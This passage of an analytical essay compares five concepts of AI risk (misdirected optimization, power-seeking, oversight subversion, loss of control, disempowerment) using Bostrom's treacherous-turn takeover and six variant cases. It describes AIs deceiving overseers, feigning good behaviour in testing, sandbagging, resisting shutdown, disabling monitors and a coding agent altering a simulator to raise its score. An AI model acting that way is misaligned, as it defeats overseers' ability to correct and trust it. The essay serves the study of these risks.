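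Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability" unless it carefully manages the pressure to deploy AI. In that state, AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. Either misalignment or a malfunction could be the trigger, so solving alignment would not remove the danger.

### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

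Stix and colleagues also tried to bring order to the definitions by distinguishing degrees. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. They then plotted the scenarios by severity, meaning how many people the event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. This gave three degrees:

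- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

The border between deviation and bounded loss is at $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted threshold from a US government assessment of national-level events. The graph converts dollars into a score on a logarithmic scale:

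score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

Damage of $1.4 billion scores 62, and the top of the scale, $550 trillion, scores 100. If the botnet Amodei fears did $300 billion of damage, it would score about 78, well inside the bounded range.

The takeover case ends in strict loss without passing through a bounded stage. By this measure, the truck crash and the drone strike early in Bostrom's story are deviations, and the next failure is permanent. People never get the chance to lose control of something important, regain it with great difficulty and become more careful, because the AI does not openly misbehave until it has a decisive strategic advantage. A botnet of the kind Amodei described would be an example of a bounded stage.

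The graph cannot distinguish a short, terrible event from a milder one that never ends, and this weakness bears on the takeover. Stix and colleagues could not estimate persistence separately, so they used the same economic figure for both axes, which puts every scenario on the diagonal.

Suppose an AI takes over permanently, kills nobody and keeps everyone comfortable. The loss of control would be as permanent as extinction, but the economic damage might be small. Stix and colleagues set their upper boundary at the point where humanity absolutely loses control over its future, so this takeover would count as strict loss of control. But their standard example is extinction, and they left human disempowerment out of the study because it was too uncertain.

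### Control as setting and achieving goals

Much of this literature discusses losing control without explaining what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen whatever anyone does, and someone who wins a fair lottery doesn't control the result, because they couldn't win reliably. Influence over other things matters only so far as it helps people get what they want. A farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook, for example, will still go hungry.

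Whoever is in control, whether a person, a company or humanity as a whole, needs four things:

- Goal-setting: the ability to choose goals and to change them later.
- A working control loop: a repeated cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening.
- Requisite variety: enough different responses, with enough force and speed, to cope with whatever gets in the way.
- Aligned subsystems: parts whose own goals fit the overall goal well enough.

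In Bostrom's story, the AI is a subsystem of the research group. On the strategic route to the treacherous turn, alignment fails first, while the AI is still in the sandbox. Sensing fails next, because the AI's good behaviour misleads the people watching it. They then make the bad decision to release it.

As the AI grows stronger, its makers no longer have enough variety in their responses to control it. It can counter anything they do, which in these terms is a decisive strategic advantage. Intervention fails only at the strike, when somebody tries to stop the AI. Goal-setting probably lasts longest, since survivors can still want things and make plans, but Chin and colleagues also count being stuck in a loop of unobtainable goals as a partial failure of goal-setting.

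In the discovery route, it is harder to say which condition fails first. While the AI can please its sponsor only by being helpful, its goal is close enough to the sponsor's to meet Chin and colleagues' requirement of sufficient alignment. Sensing also works, because the AI has nothing to hide. If the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage before it thinks of the electrodes, variety fails first. People could no longer stop the AI if it resisted, but it isn't resisting, so they have no occasion to find this out.

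One could object that the AI's goal was a poor proxy from the start, so alignment had failed on the first day here as well. That reading is reasonable but strict. Most organisations contain people whose motives would cause trouble if they became all-powerful, yet still achieve their goals.

Chin and colleagues' most distinctive claim is that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. This differs from "control inversion", an idea Barrett and colleagues found in the literature, in which the AI comes to control its controllers. One of Chin and colleagues' examples is a court swamped with fake evidence that people have generated with AI. The judges are as able as before, but they face more disturbances than they can handle, so the court can no longer reliably reach its goal of deciding cases correctly. No AI has gained power over the court, and the AI involved may be quite simple. Similarly,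 a company can lose control if it cuts staff on the false assumption that AI can replace them.

Chin and colleagues acknowledge that, by this standard, the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time. The definition covers everything from a court overloaded with paperwork to the end of the world, so it is of little use until someone specifies who has lost control and at what level.

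People may lose control of an AI without losing control of what they care about. Suppose nobody can switch off an AI, but it reliably does what people ask and adjusts when they change their minds. By the EU Code's wording, people have lost control of the model. For Chin and colleagues, they may still be in control, unless one of their goals is to switch it off.

### What counts as subverting oversight

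Oversight subversion is less often a defined term, but several official and company documents describe it in similar language. The EU Code lists undermining oversight in pursuit of a goal under deception, and one of its examples is a model that detects a test and deliberately underperforms.

Under the Senate bill, an AI that subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms creates a loss-of-control scenario. The bill also defines "scheming behavior", which means deceiving designers or operators and includes attempts to subvert those mechanisms. A failed attempt can therefore count as scheming behavior.

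Anthropic's constitution describes how its Claude models should behave. According to the company's summary, *Claude new constitution*, Claude should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct its values and behaviour during this period of AI development. The full text of January 2026, as quoted by Shany in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, refers more narrowly to "appropriate" human mechanisms. Claude may openly disagree with a correction, but it may not resist by lying or sabotage. Under this rule, a model does not subvert oversight by arguing with its overseers or by disobeying a thief who has stolen it.

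Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, in the part that Stix and colleagues quote, addresses capabilities that could help an AI "undermine human control". Meta's 2026 policy, as Chin and colleagues summarise it, similarly includes a model's awareness that someone is testing or monitoring it. A model could have such capabilities and never use them against its overseers.

These descriptions leave open how much intention subversion requires. When the coding agent in the grid example from Marklund and colleagues alters the simulator to raise its score, it removes one of the company's means of checking its work, but it may have no beliefs about its overseers. The bill's definition of scheming probably would not cover this, because that definition involves behaviour meant to deceive people. The word "undermine" would cover it if read as describing an effect. In the takeover case, the AI's intention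 is hardly in doubt once it has turned, since it understands what its overseers could do and acts to prevent it.

### An act and a condition

Oversight subversion is something an AI does, while loss of control is a situation people are in. Either can occur without the other. For example, an AI that disables one monitor has subverted oversight, but people have kept control if another monitor alerts the staff and they shut the AI down.

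People can also lose control of an AI that has not subverted oversight. Suppose a company publishes the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) of a highly autonomous model, and thousands of people copy them. Nobody can then reliably modify or shut down every copy, even though the model did nothing to cause this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes deliberate release among the ways people could lose control. Passive loss of control and malfunctions don't require subversion either.

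Because loss of control over an AI is a condition, some people regard it as harmful even when nothing else goes wrong. Barrett and colleagues report one such view, that it is a psychological harm in its own right. On the more common view, it is a hazard that may lead to harm. On the first view, a takeover would be harmful even if it left everyone safe and comfortable, while on the second, the harm would depend on what the AI did with its power.

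The two concepts can also apply at different times within one takeover. On the strategic route, subversion may begin long before people lose control. In AI 2027, Agent-4 underperforms on research that might expose it while a committee can still vote to stop using it. On the discovery route, people may lose control first. Once the AI has a decisive strategic advantage, people control it only as long as it cooperates, but it does not resist them until it has thought of the electrodes.

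On the last day before the electrodes, people could perhaps still have shut the AI down, but only because it had not yet found a reason to object. Whether that counts as control depends on what "reliably" means in the EU Code.

### When one concept contains another

Carlsmith uses "loss of control" more narrowly than any of the official documents. For him, an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, such as resisting correction, misrepresenting its motives or acquiring unauthorised resources. He reserves "loss of control" for the extreme case, in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and people are sidelined or dead.

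He prefers this term to "AI takeover", which to him suggests a single coordinated effort. Many AIs could go rogue separately, for different reasons, and still end up with all the power while they continue to fight and trade with one another.

Carlsmith's definition of loss of control excludes cases where people freely hand the world to AIs that are not rogue, even though those people no longer have control. It also excludes malfunctions and the publication of a model's weights, unless rogue behaviour follows. The definition suits his purpose, which was to describe the failure that a solution to the alignment problem must avoid.

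It also merges two of the concepts by making power-seeking part of what loss of control means. Several of the behaviours on his list are also oversight subversion. The claim that loss of control comes from power-seeking is then true by definition. Under the EU Code, evidence could count against that claim, because power-seeking is only one of several possible causes the Code lists.

The U.S. Senate bill merges the concepts differently. Carlsmith requires rogue power-seeking for a loss of control, while under the bill either an unintended goal or the subversion of oversight is enough. If an AI pursued the wrong goal for a minute before an engineer easily switched it off, the bill would count this as a loss-of-control scenario, but Carlsmith would not, because the AI never came close to taking power.

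## Disempowerment in the takeover

Disempowerment concerns what people lose, whatever the cause, so it can apply even if no AI wants power, resists correction or pursues a badly chosen objective. In the takeover case, it describes the world after the strike, when people no longer have a say in what happens.

Disempowerment ranks with extinction as a catastrophe only if it lasts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and never again having a realistic way to restore it. Disempowered people might still be numerous and prosperous. Automation alone does not meet the definition, because people who hand a task to a machine can often take it back. The takeover case does, because a permanent result is one of its six defining features.

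### Power to act and power over others

Many arguments about takeover try to show that AI systems could gain enormous power and then assume that people would lose theirs. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales examined that assumption. Bales distinguished power to act, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power over others, the ability to make people do what they otherwise wouldn't.

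A simple argument for disempowerment runs as follows:

1. Whoever gains power over others disempowers them.
2. AI systems will gain power to act.
3. Therefore, AI systems will disempower people.

The conclusion does not follow, because "power" means something different in each premise. The usual reason for expecting AIs to gain power is that power helps with many different goals, as in Carlsmith's definition. This is power to act, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, and the patients may be able to do more too.

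The first premise also needs a qualification. An honourable basketball coach has power over the players, deciding how they train and where they play, but uses it with their consent and for their benefit. Bales therefore counted only illegitimate power over others as disempowering, and called such power domination.

The argument can be repaired by showing either that AIs would gain illegitimate power over people as well as power to act, or that AIs would harm people's own power while gaining or using theirs. The second repair needs support because one party's gain does not always harm another. A company that invents a better mining method may leave everyone with more metal, while a thief gains only what the victim loses. Two parties can also compete for the same limited supply without either stealing from the other.

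### Three kinds of loss

Bales described three forms of human disempowerment:

- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation: people lose the power to build good lives, including the ability to get food and shelter, form relationships and find meaning.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

Some philosophers hold that an agent dominates people if it is able to control them, even if it never does. By that standard, domination begins as soon as the AI has a decisive strategic advantage, before it strikes. On the discovery route to the treacherous turn, the AI may still be sincerely helpful at that point.

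Active domination, in which the AI uses its power over people, is less certain. Bales suggested that an AI might want to control people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Both reasons weaken if the AI is far more capable than people, because it can do the work better itself and has little to fear from them. These reasons are therefore strongest in what Bales called a "Goldilocks zone", where an AI is strong enough to overpower people but not so strong that it has no use for them.

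The most extreme takeover can therefore fit active domination less well than a milder one. Bostrom's AI puts electrodes in its sponsor's brain, but it doesn't need the sponsor to do anything. Agent-5 in AI 2027 is closer to active domination, because it still depends on people while it helps start a build-up of robots and weapons. But it gets its way mainly as a trusted adviser, so calling this domination requires a view about when influence becomes illegitimate.

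The zone might not exist, because any AI able to overpower people might already be too capable to need them. Or, if AI capabilities grow steadily, a system might pass through the zone, controlling people for a while and then leaving them alone. Even an AI that feared interference might only need to keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments do now.

Another reason for doubt is that an AI might do better by trading with people than by forcing them to work. People could retaliate against force by using the AIs they still controlled or by allying with rival systems. This matters much less in a takeover, where the AI has no rivals and nobody can retaliate. Its decisive strategic advantage makes force easy to use, but may also leave it with little reason to rule anyone.

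An AI could incapacitate people without giving them orders, by taking the land, energy and materials they need, even if they posed no threat and had nothing to offer. How much it would take depends on what Bales called the scope of its goals. A stock-trading system with the narrow goal of advising on one trade within the next minute would need few resources. If its goal were to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, it would always have a use for more. Yudkowsky has extended this reasoning to human bodies, which are also made of atoms an AI could use.

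Broad goals matter for disenfranchisement for a similar reason. An AI whose plans extend over centuries and require vast resources would want civilisation to serve those plans, while one that cares only about a single stock trade gains nothing by directing civilisation. Bales thought it an open empirical question whether AIs will develop such broad goals.

If seizing control is easy enough, however, it may be a good strategy even for an AI with narrow goals, as in Bostrom's paperclip example. Bales accepted that this is possible for a coalition of AIs but noted that it relies on strong assumptions about their power and ability to coordinate.

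Disenfranchisement fits the takeover case best. If everyone dies, humanity has no influence over what follows. If people survive, the AI still makes the decisions that shape the future, even if it doesn't rule them.

In one of Bales's examples, people keep most of Earth's resources and build a flourishing society, while AIs use the rest of the Milky Way for their own civilisation. The AIs might leave Earth alone because they have minimal concern for people, or because people have weapons that make an attack too risky. Nobody dominates or incapacitates these people, but they have a say in almost nothing that happens. Bales left partly open whether this is disempowerment, since that depends on how bad the arrangement is.

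Bales concluded that the case for disempowerment is fairly strong if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right about AI's capabilities and goals, but that the arguments for those assumptions are speculative. This is a reasonable assessment of how likely a takeover is. Within the story, those assumptions hold, and the remaining uncertainty is which kind of disempowerment people would suffer.

### Losing power without a takeover

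Bales mostly set aside cases in which many AI systems, each with modest goals, together cause people a serious loss. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) described a danger of this kind in the best-known account of gradual handover, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that people could permanently lose influence even if AI improved only step by step and no AIs worked together to seize power.

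Their argument begins with why economies, cultures and states serve people. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. This dependence gives institutions a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. The dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

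AI could end this dependence on human labor by doing the work better or more cheaply. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. AI could also remove a check on culture. Until now, belief systems that led their followers to stop working or having children have tended to die out with them. If AIs produce most of what people read and watch, such beliefs could spread anyway.

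In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary that largely endorses the argument, Zvi Mowshowitz added the threat of revolt as a check on rulers. Even dictators have had to keep enough people alive and willing to work and fight. Strikes and rebellions lose much of their force once machines can work and fight instead.

Kulveit and colleagues argued that even if people saw this coming and tried to stop it, losing influence in one area would make it harder to resist in the others. For example, citizens might ask the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from AI can spend some of their growing wealth on changing laws and public opinion. Companies that refuse to replace people may lose out to competitors that do replace them. In the end, people would be unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and some might not be able to obtain what they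 need to survive.

In Bales's terms, this account begins with disenfranchisement, may lead to incapacitation, and does not require domination. The process also overlaps with passive loss of control, although Kulveit and colleagues emphasised institutions' incentives more than individuals' reliance on AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) distinguishes this structural loss from the disempowerment of individual users, such as people whose conversations with an AI distort their picture of reality.

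Mowshowitz expected even this "gradual" change to take only a few years, and reported another commentator's estimate of perhaps five to ten. People might lose the ability to reverse it sooner than that.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies the distinction between decisive and accumulative loss to existential catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions weaken society until even a modest shock can cause irreversible collapse.

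The sudden takeover is a standard example of a decisive catastrophe. It begins with one superintelligent AI whose influence can reach almost every part of society, and each resource the AI acquires makes the next easier to get. An accumulative catastrophe instead begins with many AI systems that each do local damage. The damage spreads through particular sectors, such as finance or the media, and grows as problems in one sector worsen those in another.

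Kasirzadeh illustrated this with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which no single AI system causes the catastrophe and none has to seek power. Fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments constantly monitor their citizens, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts cause financial crashes and riots, governments are too distrusted and too busy at home to respond jointly, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

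Kulveit and colleagues feared an economy that could keep growing while it served people less and less. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, by contrast, the economy and the state break down, and people lose power that nobody else necessarily gains. Both accounts describe a slow build-up, but someone watching for economic trouble might notice Kasirzadeh's danger and miss the one that worried Kulveit and colleagues.

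The claim that recovery would be impossible is the weakest part of the accumulative account. Kasirzadeh considered the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replied that today's world is far more interconnected. Her example was COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but most of the disrupted systems later recovered.

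### If the AIs do what their owners want

Gradual disempowerment is supposed to be possible even if developers learn to make each AI do what its owner wants. The researcher Tom Davidson disputed this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025, arguing that the most convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI or leave power with a small group of people.

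People might stop earning wages, but some would still own companies, land and computers. AIs could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax the AIs' income. People with money would also influence culture by choosing what to pay for. Davidson found it especially hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the largest AI companies would lose power. There are only dozens of them, they would have strong reasons to cooperate, and honest AI advisers could warn them of the danger. Davidson guessed that everyone being disempowered despite aligned AI was about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

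Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that formal ownership and office may not amount to real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name. Centuries ago the king had a large say in what was collected and could spend the money, but now he has almost no control over either. Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them. Kulveit expected a government's AIs to serve the government as an institution, with officials approving decisions they no longer really made. If the AIs served the president personally instead, the country would be on its way to a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

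Davidson asked why officials would not notice this and change the AI's goals, or why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. Another commenter pointed out that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were beheaded, and later kings gave up power partly because they knew what could happen if they refused. On that reading, the history of monarchy looks more like a violent AI takeover, followed by the surrender of other countries, than like a peaceful, gradual loss of power.

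A co-author of Kulveit's offered a different defence. Leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and an AI then takes over their domain. Others would have to make similar bargains to keep up. But the co-author mainly worried that making AI safe would reduce its performance so much that competition would prevent people from using the safer systems. The AIs in use would then be misaligned even though a technical solution existed.

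That defence gives up some of the original claim, because it again relies partly on misaligned AI. Davidson accepted that competition might push people to hand power to such systems. In the same notes, Davidson had sketched a scenario in which AIs never seek power but divert more than 99% of resources to their own ends and return a tiny benefit to their owners. Davidson found this scenario coherent and more convincing than expected, but still thought such an extreme outcome unlikely.

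Mowshowitz doubted the economist Tyler Cowen's apparent assumption that humans would keep control of AIs merely by owning them. He expected many owners to make their AIs autonomous on purpose, because constant supervision would put the owners at a disadvantage.

So far, the argument is more persuasive about how most people could lose influence than about how everyone could. By Bales's definition, humanity is not disenfranchised as long as humans control civilisation, even if only one dictator does. To the billions without power, it might make little difference whether a few humans or many AIs were in charge. Whether a concentration of human power counts as disempowerment therefore depends on whether the concept applies to humanity as a whole or to most people.

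Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected on sociological grounds that both gradual accounts, Kulveit and colleagues' and Kasirzadeh's, include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, political organisation and open conflict. Jedlička thought that the mere expectation of advanced AI could provoke social upheaval before the technology arrived, and that the upheaval could send events in several directions.

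The criticism is a little too strong, since neither account ignores resistance entirely. Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people might fail to coordinate, and Kasirzadeh describes citizens whose resistance to surveillance leads governments to watch them more closely. But both accounts assume that resistance mostly fails, without showing that it must. In a gradual process, people have years to learn from their failures and try again, whereas Bostrom's seed AI produces reassuring test results until it strikes.

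## Why the five concepts agree on this case and which changes divide them

A gradual handover and Bostrom's takeover can both leave people unable to shape their future, but only the takeover clearly fits all five concepts of misalignment. This is mainly because the AI's decisive strategic advantage makes otherwise uncertain steps nearly certain. An AI with this advantage that fits one concept will almost always fit the rest.

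### Four links

In the takeover, each concept describes a step that leads to the next. The AI competently pursues the wrong goal (misdirected optimization) and seeks power because it would help (power-seeking). Its overseers stand in the way, so it defeats their attempts to watch, correct or shut it down (oversight subversion). They then no longer control it (loss of control), and because nobody else can stop it either, humanity loses its say over the future (disempowerment).

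When the AI is weaker, any one of these problems can occur without leading to the next. An AI with a wrong goal may decide that grabbing power is not worth the risk of getting caught. One that wants power may earn money openly while its overseers watch. One that disables a monitor may trigger another, and people who have lost control of one AI may still control everything else.

An AI with a decisive strategic advantage is so unlikely to fail that even a slight preference for a world it controls can make a takeover worthwhile. It has little reason to accept supervision that limits what it can get. A second monitor doesn't help if nobody can act on its alarm, and people cannot work around an AI stronger than everyone else combined. Developers might control a misaligned AI with sufficient safety measures, but *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose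 AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that what counts as sufficient depends on how capable the AI is.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each link holds 99% of the time if the previous one has held. The probability that all four hold is 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. If each link holds only 60% of the time, the probability is 0.6⁴, or about 0.13.

The same numbers give a rough estimate of how often the concepts would disagree. Five concepts form ten pairs, and a pair disagrees about a case when only one of its concepts applies. A one-against-four split produces four disagreements, and a two-against-three split produces six, the maximum. If every case starts with a wrong goal and stops at the first broken link, the average is about 0.2 disagreements per case when each link has a 0.99 probability of holding, and about 4.2 when that probability is 0.6.

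Carlsmith used this kind of multiplication in his 2021 report on power-seeking AI. He split the argument into six claims and gave a 65% probability to the first, that it will become feasible to build capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works. According to *Threat Model Literature Review*, which safety researchers at DeepMind published in 2022, the product was a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. The other five probabilities must therefore have averaged about 60%. Several of the claims are about whether people will build and deploy such systems, which Bostrom's story assumes.

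The DeepMind reviewers worried that this method might bias the answer downwards, because people hesitate to put close to 100% on any single claim. Their hesitation makes sense when nobody knows how powerful the AI will be. Once the AI has a decisive strategic advantage, most of the remaining steps should be assigned probabilities close to 100%.

Nobody has measured how the properties that could contribute to a loss of control are linked in practice. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for eight of them, including strategic deception and the ability to self-replicate, but chose not to combine the ratings into one estimate. The accounts of catastrophe they reviewed treat these properties as necessary, but nobody has shown that all of them together would be enough, or how they would combine.

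### How much the advantage explains

People who argue that a takeover is likely often rely on the AI having a decisive strategic advantage more than they say. An AI might not want to take over if doing so would ruin the world or sacrifice something else it values. One can reply that a sufficiently powerful AI could avoid both problems, but Carlsmith notes in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that this reply requires an even more powerful AI than the original argument assumed.

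The argument changes quickly if the AI is a little weaker. Bostrom's AI that wants at least one paperclip would find a takeover less appealing if there were a 1% chance that people would shut it down and destroy the paperclip. An AI that can win only by a few specific means, such as lying to people or hacking data centres, would also have more trouble finding a way to take over that its inhibitions don't block. Carlsmith thought that even fairly imprecise training against such behaviour might then be enough in some cases.

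Even with a decisive strategic advantage, the first link is the least secure. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that a takeover could be easy and still not be worth it. An AI might grow rich lawfully by selling its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips, so the question is how much more it would gain by taking over. Another commenter replied that Carlsmith's premise of a very easy takeover rules out high costs and a serious risk of failure. That addresses the costs but not the size of the gain, so an AI that could easily take over might still not want to, depending on its goal.

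Suddenness matters much less. Suppose many AIs work throughout the economy for years, and one of them slowly buys more hardware, improves itself and pulls ahead of the others until nobody can stop it. If it then takes over in pursuit of a goal nobody intended, all five concepts apply even though its rise was slow. An AI that attempts a sudden takeover without a decisive strategic advantage may fail, and then the concepts disagree.

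### Where the wrong goal comes from

The DeepMind review also shows that researchers explain the origin of the wrong goal differently but agree about what happens next. It sorts ten accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe by technical cause and by the path from that cause to disaster.

One cause is specification gaming, in which developers reward the wrong thing. For example, an AI rewarded according to a temperature sensor may learn to tamper with the sensor instead of heating the room. The other cause is goal misgeneralization, in which the reward is correct but the AI learns a different goal that also worked in training, as when an agent learned to value keys more than the chests they opened. The path is either misaligned power-seeking or an interaction between many systems that people depend on and cannot easily stop.

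| Technical cause | Accounts that lead to misaligned power-seeking | Accounts that lead to an interaction of many systems |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | 1 | 2 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 5 | 0 |

Eight of the ten accounts involve power-seeking, whatever caused the wrong goal. Once such an AI can take over, the cause may make no practical difference, because people can no longer correct the goal. The cause might matter earlier, while the AI is still weak. An AI that learned a badly specified goal is more likely to want something people can recognise, such as maximum production, so people might be able to bargain with it. They would have less to offer an AI with an arbitrary goal.

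Neither of the other two accounts requires a single AI with a decisive strategic advantage. In one, by the researcher Paul Christiano, AIs become extremely good at meeting easily measured targets. People correct the worst results for a while by changing laws and incentives, but their ability to design good targets falls further and further behind. There may be no moment when society realises it has lost its influence. Christiano's later comments suggest that he imagined some power-seeking in this story. The reviewers analysed a version without it, partly because that version differed most from the other stories.

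The remaining account, by the researcher Andrew Critch, begins with companies automating one type of job and then another. Soon the automated companies trade mostly with each other, and even their board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. It doesn't matter which jobs are automated first or which companies take part, because competition pushes the whole system towards the same result.

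Anyone who tells a slow story like these has to explain why people keep using the AIs despite years of visible trouble. The usual answer is that the AIs are profitable and anyone who gives them up falls behind. Bostrom's story doesn't need such strong competitive pressure after the AI's release, because people have no time to change course. Competition may well be strong enough in practice, but people can regulate it or agree to limit it, so the steps in a slow story follow from each other less reliably than the steps in Bostrom's.

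### Six changed cases

Bostrom's story can change in at least six ways that matter to the five concepts. Some changes affect more than one feature of the story. For example, an AI with no goal also cannot plan a strike.

- No concealment: the AI has nothing to hide before it strikes, as on the discovery route to the treacherous turn.
- Contained attempt: the AI disables a monitor and tries to seize control, but people stop it.
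- Gradual handover: many AIs slowly take over economic roles and decisions, and each does what its owner wants.
- Small group's orders: a few people tell an AI to seize the world for them, and it obeys.
- Good goals: an AI that wants people to flourish takes over without permission to make sure that they do.
- Malfunction: an AI that runs critical infrastructure breaks down, and for several days nobody can stop it.

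The verdicts on these cases depend on the definitions used. In the table, power-seeking counts only if neither the AI's designers nor its users intended it. Oversight subversion may be open or secret. Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI cannot reliably steer, correct or stop it, even if only temporarily. Disempowerment must be permanent and affect most people, but not necessarily everyone.

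| Case | Misdirected optimization | Power-seeking | Oversight subversion | Loss of control | Disempowerment | Disagreements among ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original takeover | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| No concealment | Yes | Yes | Yes (disputed) | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Contained attempt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (disputed) | No | 6 |
| Gradual handover | No (disputed) | No | No | Yes (disputed) | Yes | 6 |
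| Small group's orders | No | No (disputed) | No | No (disputed) | Yes (disputed) | 4 |
| Good goals | No (disputed) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Malfunction | No | No | No | Yes (disputed) | No (disputed) | 4 |

Removing the concealment makes the least difference, because it could affect only oversight subversion, and only if that concept requires deceit. The EU Code of Practice lists the undermining of oversight under deception. If this means that deceit is essential, an open strike would not count, and oversight subversion would be the only one of the five concepts to exclude the case. A definition that doesn't require deceit seems better, because an AI that openly destroys its off switch has defeated oversight as thoroughly as one that does so secretly.

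An attempted takeover that people contain divides the concepts most evenly. The AI still had the wrong goal, sought power and attacked its overseers, but it is less clear whether people lost control. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study that measures power-seeking in leading AI models, counts control as lost only if people cannot reliably adjust an AI's behaviour through oversight, correction or shutdown. It distinguishes this from single unsanctioned acts in controlled settings.

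Uuk and colleagues used a broader definition, in which developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. A surprise attack could meet that definition even if the developers ended it within an hour, which would reduce the disagreements from six to four. Including prediction makes the concept very broad, since developers often fail to predict what ordinary software will do. If the AI did enormous damage before people contained it, the case would also count as a bounded loss of control, the middle of the three degrees described by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues.

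In the gradual handover, people lose control and power even though no AI seizes either. Misdirected optimization applies in Christiano's story, where the AIs pursue measurable targets that stand in for what people care about, but not if each AI does what its owner wants. Each version produces six disagreements between pairs of concepts. If loss of control covers only AIs that actively resist people, as in Carlsmith's definition, disempowerment is the only concept that fits the version with obedient AIs, and the disagreements in that version fall to four.

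A takeover on a small group's orders raises the question of whose control and whose power matter. Chin and colleagues treat control as relative to a particular person or group, so the people giving the orders have kept control while nearly everyone else has lost it. If the definition of loss of control counts everyone else's loss, there are six disagreements instead of four.

Power-seeking is also open to dispute, because the AI seizes power on behalf of people who want it to. The talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* proposes a broader category, the "misaligned coalition", meaning a group of people and AIs that together try to gain power illegitimately. The AI's obedience doesn't matter under that definition. Someone might instead say that humanity is not disempowered while any humans rule. If the other four definitions stay as they are in the table, the five concepts would then agree, but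 none would cover the catastrophe of a dictator conquering the world with AI.

The case of the AI with good goals depends on what its makers intended. If they wanted it to help people and also to leave people in charge, an AI that takes over is not pursuing their whole objective, so misdirected optimization applies and all five concepts agree again. Uuk and colleagues similarly say that an AI perfectly aligned with its developers will remain controllable. If the makers wanted a takeover, this becomes the case of the small group. The "no" in the table therefore fits only an AI whose makers specified good outcomes for people and had no intention either way about who should be in charge. People would be disempowered in any version where they permanently lose their say over the future, however well the AI treats them.

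An AI doesn't need a goal to malfunction. Chin and colleagues give the example of AI agents that worked on the code of Amazon's cloud service and accidentally shut it down, disrupting communications around the world. They treat such disruption as a way for people to lose control. *SysAdmin* instead defines loss of control as the result of capable AI combined with misaligned propensities, meaning tendencies to behave in ways people don't want. Under that definition, none of the five concepts applies to a breakdown that involves no such tendency. Under Chin and colleagues' view, loss of control applies and the other four concepts don't, which makes four disagreements between pairs of concepts. If the breakdown does so much damage that people permanently lose the means to live well, disempowerment applies too, and the number of disagreements rises to six.

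In another of Christiano's stories, automated systems fail one after another during a crisis until nobody can recover. The AIs act deliberately, because they have learned to seek influence and no longer gain it by obeying. Someone who saw only the collapse could easily confuse this with a malfunction.

Across the six changed cases, the concepts disagree in 24 of the 60 comparisons between pairs of concepts. Twenty of those disagreements are between a concept that describes the AI (misdirected optimization, power-seeking or oversight subversion) and one that describes people's situation (loss of control or disempowerment). These totals depend on the cases chosen. For instance, power-seeking and oversight subversion receive the same verdict in all six cases, but they would receive different verdicts for Marklund and colleagues' coding agent, which alters a simulator but seeks no power.

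### Stages of one process

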